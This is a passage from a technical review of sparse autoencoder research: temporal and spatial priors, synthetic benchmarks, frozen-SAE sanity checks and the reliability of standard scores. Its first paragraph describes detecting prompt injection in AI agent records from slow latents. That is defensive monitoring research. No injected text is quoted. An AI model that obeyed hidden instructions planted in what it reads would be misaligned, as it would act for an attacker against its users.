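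Luo and colleagues also tested whether slow latents could help detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. They ran Gemma-2-2B on records of agents at work and trained a linear classifier to recognise an injection from the codes at the end of the suspicious text. They then applied the same classifier up to 350 tokens later. They used only failed attacks, so that the agent's misbehaviour could not reveal the injection. Fast latents and ordinary SAEs detected the injection best at first but fell towards chance, while the slowest 1% of latents kept a clearer signal. Pushing Gemma's activation along a direction built from the slow latents also made the model more likely to answer that an injection had occurred.

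The running average alone probably does not explain why the signal lasted so long. The slowest Gemma latent that Luo and colleagues list as an example has a persistence of 0.918, so only 1.4% of its value would remain after 50 tokens. Unless the classifier relied on much slower latents, most of the signal must have come from latents that turned on again because the network itself still represented the injection.

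### Smooth and local codes for images

Spatial-SAE, introduced in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, treats image patches as points on a grid and links those that are close together. A running average along one line does not suit patches, because they have neighbours on all sides. Spatial-SAE is meant to prevent fragmentation, where a latent for grass fails to activate on some patches of a lawn and other latents activate there instead.

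The code of patch i is the sum of a smooth part sᵢ, for things that extend over several patches, and a local part rᵢ, for things such as a thin pole or the edge of an object. The training loss includes the term

(μ/2) × [Σ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² + κΣ‖rᵢ‖² − Σ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²]

The first and last sums run over pairs of linked patches, and the middle one runs over all patches. The weight μ sets the strength of the whole term. The number κ depends on the grid and is just large enough to keep the penalty on the local part from becoming negative. For three patches in a row, κ is 3, and a single latent has these penalties, leaving out the factor μ/2:

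| Values on the three patches | Penalty in the smooth part | Penalty in the local part |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 4 |

A latent that is active on all three patches has a lower penalty in the smooth part, while one that is active only on the middle patch has a lower penalty in the local part. The penalty also discourages splitting a concept across latents. Suppose two atoms are so alike that either can represent grass. An ordinary SAE has the same loss whether one latent covers all three patches or the two alternate. In the smooth part, the penalty is 0 for one latent covering all three, but 2 + 2 = 4 for two latents with the values 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 0.

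The encoder computes a patch's smooth code from its 12 nearest neighbours, without using the patch itself. It then subtracts the smooth code's reconstruction from the patch's activation and encodes the remainder as the local code. The smooth and local codes each have their own share of the atoms and active latents.

The researchers first tested Spatial-SAE on synthetic 16 × 16 grids with 256 known concepts. They varied the size and smoothness of the regions and compared Spatial-SAE with an ordinary SAE in 300 runs for each of four designs. Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better in every run with TopK and BatchTopK, in 98.7% of runs with JumpReLU and in 85.7% with ReLU. It reconstructed the data less well than the ordinary SAE with every design except JumpReLU.

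However, the comparison was uneven. Spatial-SAE received the true smooth and local parts of the data as separate inputs, while the ordinary SAE received only their sum. In a further experiment with TopK, a model with the separate inputs but no spatial penalty beat the ordinary SAE in 99% of configurations. Adding a weak penalty improved recovery further in 96% of configurations, but the strongest penalty did so in only 64%. The penalty therefore helps, but Spatial-SAE's advantage over the ordinary SAE comes largely from the separate inputs.

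On DINOv2, Spatial-SAE had to separate the two parts itself. The researchers used photographs from ADE20K, a collection in which people have labelled the objects and surfaces in each scene. For each class, they found the latent with the best F1 score and divided that score by the score of a linear classifier trained with the labels. This relative score rose for all four designs. The results for TopK were:

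| Active latents | Ordinary SAE: variance explained | Ordinary SAE: relative F1 | Spatial-SAE: variance explained | Spatial-SAE: relative F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.1% | 58.0% | 45.1% | 67.0% |
| 16 | 70.4% | 57.5% | 52.4% | 65.4% |
| 64 | 83.3% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 61.0% |

With 16 active latents, Spatial-SAE gained about 8 points in relative F1 but lost 18 points of explained variance. It may be fairer to compare SAEs that reconstruct equally well. Spatial-SAE with 64 active latents explained as much variance as the ordinary SAE with 8. In that comparison, its advantage in relative F1 was only 3 points, close to the variation between training runs.

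The loss was greatest for fine detail. The ordinary SAE's explained variance was higher by 0.11 for patterns that vary slowly across the image and by 0.37 for patterns that change from patch to patch. The researchers argue that concepts rarely take the form of such fine patterns. That is reasonable for lawns and ceilings, but the labels the researchers used mark objects and surfaces, so the F1 scores would not show the loss of a concept such as a texture or the corner of an object.

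### Does the prior create the coherence it finds?

Attention mixes information from other tokens or patches into every activation, so an ordinary SAE can have a latent for a text's subject that stays active at every token, even though the SAE encodes each token separately. If a design averages over neighbours, its codes will look coherent whatever it has learned. For example, if a latent's new values are independent random numbers and its persistence is 0.9, its running values at neighbouring tokens will still have a correlation of 0.9.

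This objection applies to the smooth paths through the dialogues, since the predictable code is an average over earlier tokens. It also applies to the comparison between events in a story. Two tokens from the same event are usually closer together than two from different events, so any code that changes slowly would make them more similar. Spatial-SAE's encoder also has some smoothness built in, because adjacent patches share half of their 12 neighbours.

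The shuffled-document control rules out one version of the objection. Luo and colleagues measured persistence in ordinary SAEs, which have no temporal prior, and most of it disappeared when the sentences came from different documents. The Spatial-SAE paper ran a similar control on DINOv2's activations before training any SAE on them. A patch's true neighbours explained more of its activation than the same number of patches chosen at random from the same image. Both controls show that activations at different positions are related, so it is wrong to assume they are independent, but neither control shows that the codes learned under a different assumption are correct.

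Luo and colleagues also checked how much of the coherence came from averaging. In a sequence of sentences on four subjects, nearly all of the visible structure came from the running average. The average similarity between the slow latents' running values was 0.57 higher within a subject than between subjects, but for the same latents' new values, before averaging, the difference was only 0.03.

That does not make the structure an illusion, because averaging can bring out a weak signal that is really there. To see what a Persistent SAE adds, Luo and colleagues averaged the codes of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE after training. They then trained linear classifiers to identify the subject of a text from 1% of the latents or from all of them. In this table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

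| Codes for Gemma-2-2B | Variance explained | Subject from 1% of latents | Subject from all latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 73% | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK, averaged afterwards with ρ = 0.9 | 25% | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Persistent SAE, slowest latents first | 73% | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The ordinary SAE already contained the information about the subject, and simple averaging recovered more of it than the Persistent SAE did. But the averaged codes reconstructed the activations badly, even with a retrained decoder, which raised the explained variance only to 33%. The Persistent SAE kept its accuracy and gathered much of the information about the subject into a few latents that researchers can find without labels. (The first two rows use randomly chosen latents, because those SAEs have no learned timescales to rank them by.)

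Human labels made independently of the SAE are a better guide than smoothness, since a smooth but meaningless code would not match them. Spatial-SAE's higher F1 scores are evidence of this kind. Its researchers also compared the codes of pairs of patches the same distance apart, either within one labelled region or in different regions. Smoothness alone would affect both kinds of pair equally, yet Spatial-SAE increased the difference between them from 15.5 to 25.9 points with TopK. The story experiment would be more convincing with the same correction for distance.

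Spatial-SAE's higher F1 scores may not mean that it has learned better concepts. Labelled regions are mostly continuous, so filling the holes in a latent's map would raise its score without changing the concept it represents. Blurring an ordinary SAE's maps and rescoring them would show how much of the gain comes from filling holes. If the blurred maps matched Spatial-SAE's scores, the spatial prior would be useful for cleaning up maps but would not have improved the concepts.

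## Whether the usual scores can detect a wrong assumption

An SAE can miss a network's concepts because training went wrong, because its encoder can't isolate them, or because the network doesn't build its activations from single directions. Ideally, an SAE's scores would fall in each case and show which problem had occurred. Researchers have recently tested the standard scores on data with known features and on deliberately damaged SAEs, and several scores stayed high when they should have fallen.

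### Good reconstruction with few true features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 features present at a time. They trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, to match the number of features and the sparsity of the data. They compared each true feature with the closest atom.

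When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained roughly 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered only 7% to 9%. This fivefold difference did not show up in explained variance, which was about 71% for all four designs.

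The SAEs found mainly the most common features. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences in the data, so an SAE can explain much of the variance without learning the rest. The data contained no noise, so correct atoms with correct codes would have explained 100% of the variance. But with a real network, nobody knows how much of the unexplained variance is noise.

TopK succeeded even though it always used 20 latents and the number of features present varied from one activation to the next. BatchTopK allowed for this variation and did far worse, so TopK's success does not show that its assumption was the most accurate. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit gives training fewer ways to settle on a different dictionary.

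The task was also unusually hard for an encoder. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 features with strengths near 1 add interference of about 0.5 to the dot product for any other feature. Even if the encoder's weights equalled the true directions, more than 50 absent features would typically have a dot product above 1, so most of the 20 latents TopK selected would be wrong. No simple encoder can therefore recover the codes reliably, even though the decoder's equation holds exactly in these data.

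### Freezing parts of the SAE at random values

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts fixed at or near their random starting values:

- **Frozen decoder:** the atoms stay random and only the encoder learns. If a score stays high, it does not depend on having learned the right atoms.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, while the thresholds and atoms learn. If a score stays high, latents can earn it without learning which direction in the activations to respond to.
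- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each atom must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. If a score stays high, atoms can earn it without moving far from where they started.

These controls randomise the SAE, whereas the earlier chess experiment randomised the network under study. For BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an average of 160 active, trained on Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

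| | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how accurately a classifier can detect a labelled property, such as a text's language, from the most relevant latents. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test, RAVEL, swaps latent values between two inputs to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others. Automatic explanations scored about 0.87 for the soft-frozen decoder and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents still scored above 0.7.

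According to the paper's summary, the controls "match" trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one, and no single control did well on everything. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and in 20 of 30 for editing.

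The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can therefore turn it a good part of the way towards almost any concept. The best of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with a given concept. The soft-frozen decoder's good editing score may therefore reflect real learning. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the score fell to 0.68.

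The fully frozen controls are more convincing, particularly for probing. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with a labelled property by chance. The editing score also has a problem at other layers. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen control explained none of the variance and probed at chance, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. An SAE that has learned nothing can therefore get nearly all of the trained SAE's editing score at that layer.

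Korznikov and colleagues also found that frozen TopK SAEs scored close to trained ones on Gemma, and concluded that TopK had succeeded on synthetic data only because the setup was simple. Their evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because if the standard scores don't measure whether an SAE has recovered the true features, we can't use them to conclude that TopK failed to recover Gemma's.

### A larger synthetic benchmark

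Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench to resemble a language model more closely. Each activation has 768 dimensions and contains about 34 of 16,384 features. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 of them belong to 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be present only when its parent is present and its siblings are absent. Interference is much weaker than in the smaller experiment, at about 0.2 times a feature's strength.

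They trained SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because a language model probably has more concepts than any SAE has latents. They judged the atoms by pairing them one-to-one with the true directions and averaging the cosines. They judged the encoder by calculating each latent's F1 score as a detector for the feature that best matched its atom. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures, with an F1 score of about 0.88, despite reconstructing the activations poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs scored in the middle, close to each other. MP-SAE, which is based on matching pursuit, had the best reconstruction but did poorly on both measures of recovery.

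Linear classifiers trained with the true labels reached an average F1 score of 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. Each classifier selects a half-space, and a JumpReLU latent's receptive field is also a half-space. Suitable half-spaces therefore exist for these features, but the SAEs did not learn them. The linear representation hypothesis and the encoder's assumption both hold well here, so this failure comes from the loss, the size of the SAE or the training procedure.

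Matryoshka SAEs probably combine good recovery with poor reconstruction because absorption lowers the error and their nested loss discourages it.

The benchmark may also suit them unusually well. The smallest nested group had 128 latents, the same as the number of trees, and the roots of those trees are the commonest features. Matryoshka SAEs kept their lead when the trees were deeper, but there were still 128 of them. Korznikov and colleagues ran the benchmark with their own training settings and got a different ranking. They measured recovery by the average cosine between each true feature and its closest atom:

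| Design | Explained variance, 20 active | Recovery, 20 active | Explained variance, 100 active | Recovery, 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include TopK, but the two studies still disagree about Matryoshka SAEs, which came first in one and last in the other. Training details may explain this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many latents in Matryoshka SAEs almost never turned on at low sparsity levels, so they added a loss term for each nested group to reduce the problem. A low score on synthetic data can therefore reflect how an SAE was trained rather than the assumption behind its design.

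### How matching pursuit exploits overlap

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536 to change how much the features overlapped, since directions overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. When overlap increased, most designs explained less variance, as expected. MP-SAE explained more, even though its atoms and F1 scores got worse.

Overlap can help reconstruction by turning on a latent whose own feature is absent. Suppose that after several steps of matching pursuit, the unexplained part of an activation is (0, 1), which comes from a rare feature that has no atom. If the dictionary contains the atom (0.6, 0.8) for some other, absent feature, matching pursuit turns on that atom's latent with the value 0.8, and the squared error falls from 1 to 0.36. If the atom overlapped with the unexplained part by only 0.1, the error would fall only to 0.99.

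A one-step encoder chooses all its latents from the original activation, so it can't search for atoms that happen to fit what earlier atoms leave unexplained. This may help explain why simple encoders have been hard to beat on language models, despite the amortisation gap. The result also makes the earlier evidence for MP-SAE harder to interpret, because its high explained variance on vision models could come from a better dictionary or from using overlaps in this way.

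### Testing the scores themselves

SAEBench is the standard collection of tests for SAEs trained on language models. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined probing, automatic explanations, the editing test and two other scores:

- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on the wrong property, such as gender when it should recognise a profession. The test switches off the latents for gender and measures how much the classifier's bias shrinks.
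- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** switches off the latents for one class, such as one profession, and checks whether this harms the classifier for that class more than the others.

Chanin first created versions of these tests for SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, and applied them to 35 SAEs from five designs. For probing with 16 latents, the rank correlation between the score and the accuracy of the atoms was between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the kind of property. For probes of features too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn, the correlation was close to zero or negative, as expected. But probing could not distinguish between the better SAEs. Nearly all of them scored above 0.99 for detecting single features, although their atoms had average cosines between 0.56 and 0.79 with the true directions.

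At its standard setting, TPP had almost no correlation with how accurate the atoms were (−0.03). SCR's correlation was 0.65 with 10 latents switched off, but −0.64 with 500 switched off. Chanin also tested a perfect "oracle", an SAE with 4,096 true directions as its atoms and an encoder that returned their exact strengths. The oracle scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, so SCR can't be a reliable guide to choosing between designs.

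Automatic explanations and editing need real text, so Chanin could not test them in this way. He therefore damaged a public JumpReLU SAE for Gemma-2-2B, either by shuffling its atoms among the latents or by replacing its weights with random ones and adjusting the threshold to keep the same sparsity level:

| | Probing on 113 datasets | Automatic explanations | SCR | TPP | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
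| Original SAE | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.208 | 0.046 | 0.697 |
| Atoms shuffled | 0.881 | 0.790 | −0.002 | 0.004 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.745 | 0.694 | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the atoms destroys the decoder, but it did not change the scores for probing and automatic explanations. Both scores depend only on when latents are active and how strongly, so they can't test whether the atoms are accurate. On synthetic data, probing scores did correlate with the accuracy of the atoms, but probably because training that produces a good encoder usually produces a good dictionary too.

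Editing does use the decoder, and its score fell by more than half when the atoms were shuffled. But Korznikov and colleagues' SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.55 on the same layer of the same model, even though its atoms were random. That SAE's encoder had learned to work with the random atoms, whereas shuffling connects each latent to an atom that its encoder weights were not trained for. The editing score therefore seems to measure mainly whether the encoder and decoder fit together.

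Chanin also measured how much the scores vary by chance. He tested the same SAE five times and found that, when probing with one latent, a difference between two single runs must exceed 0.035 to be reliable. The gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder is smaller, at 0.03, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces chance variation. With five latents, the threshold was 0.012 and the gap between the same two SAEs was 0.05, so the trained SAE was clearly better on this more precise version of the test.

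Small improvements to a design are even harder to detect. Chanin trained four similar variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores clearly distinguished differences between the variants from random variation, and four of those measured reconstruction. The other three were two versions of probing on the 113 datasets and one of the editing scores. Some of the standard SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, and he recommends avoiding both metrics.

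### Latents that change while the scores hold steady

Reducing the training data is another way to check what the scores measure. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction and probing scores changed little, and absorption was often lower with less data. But for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the latents from the 5-million-token SAE had a close match in the 500-million-token SAE. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

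Two SAEs can therefore get similar scores with almost entirely different latents. Some of this mismatch would occur anyway, because SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds often share less than half of their latents. But different seeds alone would not explain the rise from 2% to 29%, so the latents were still changing after the scores had levelled off.

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether matching latents from SAEs trained with different seeds also have the same effect on the network. Li removed one latent's contribution from a layer of a vision model, recorded how the output changed, and then did the same with the matching latent. The pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer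 and SAE size. No pairs passed when the second SAE had a frozen random decoder.

This test detects random atoms, which several standard scores miss. Random atoms fail because two atoms need a cosine of at least 0.87 to pass at the edited layer itself, and the closest of several thousand random atoms would reach only about 0.15. The wide range among trained SAEs is more informative because it shows how often an edit depends on the seed.

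### Whether a latent drives the model's output

A latent can detect a concept well without affecting what the network does with it. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature by strength. The weakest is that the activations contain the feature, and the strongest is that it explains how the network computes its output. Probing can support only the weaker claims, so to support the stronger ones researchers have to change the feature and measure the effect on the network's behaviour.

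In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) made such changes in Gemma-2-2B, using ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs with about 65,000 latents. In one task, the prompt assigns a label to each of several pairs of words, and the model has to find one of the pairs in a list and give its label. Nine latents in the TopK SAE were active in at least 90% of the examples. Removing all nine lowered the model's accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine others that were active about as often and as strongly lowered it only to 94% on average.

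They then tested whether a latent has the same effect every time. They ran the rest of the model on the SAE's reconstruction with and without one latent, and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They repeated this in many contexts and compared the directions of the changes. In all three SAEs, few latents consistently changed the scores in the same direction.

The result depended on a latent's role. Hoang and colleagues call a latent "value-like" if it carries fixed information, such as which country a city is in, and "pointer-like" if it supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word. The effects of value-like latents more often stayed within a few directions, though rarely within one, while those of pointer-like latents were mostly scattered. For example, removing a copying latent might lower the score of "enlarged" in one prompt and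 of "Tuesday" in another. If those were the only changes, the two effects would be at right angles, even though the latent did the same job both times.

Removing a latent has inconsistent effects because later layers combine the change with the rest of the context. The removal itself always subtracts the same atom, scaled by the latent's value, so the inconsistency does not contradict the decoder's assumption that a concept always contributes the same vector. The experiment does refute the idea that a latent's description is enough to predict how steering with it will change the output. It covers only one layer of one model, but that is enough to show that good probing and explanation scores don't guarantee a predictable effect.

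### What a failure counts against

When an SAE fails on data built from single directions, the linear representation hypothesis can't be the reason. To find out whether the loss or the training procedure is responsible, researchers can start an SAE at the true dictionary and train it from there. If the SAE moves away, as in *Sparse but Wrong* when the sparsity level was too low, a different dictionary has a lower loss. If it stays, the loss at least allows the correct solution, and training from a random start has failed to reach it. This check would help explain why BatchTopK recovered almost nothing in Korznikov and colleagues' first experiment.

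The comparison with linear classifiers is the most useful test of an encoder's assumption. If well-trained linear classifiers fail on the same concepts as the SAE, perhaps no half-space isolates those concepts, which would count against the assumption. A frozen control can't settle this, because it tests whether a score depends on training the SAE, not where concepts lie.

None of these experiments tests the decoder's hypothesis. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that because SAEs fail even when the linear representation hypothesis holds, the bottleneck is the SAEs' design and training, not the hypothesis. Their results show that a false hypothesis isn't needed to explain the failures, but the hypothesis could still be false in language models and cause further failures there. SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns seen in SAEs for language models, such as the trade-off between precision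 and recall, but data built from curves might reproduce them too.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest generating synthetic data under rival hypotheses and comparing SAEs' behavior on each dataset with their behavior on language models. The comparison would be informative only where the hypotheses predict different results. For example, SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B needed many more latents to reconstruct the curve for temperature than the curve has dimensions. If SAEs showed the same pattern on synthetic curves but not on synthetic sums of single directions, even sums with realistic correlations and hierarchies, that would be evidence against the hypothesis built into the decoder.
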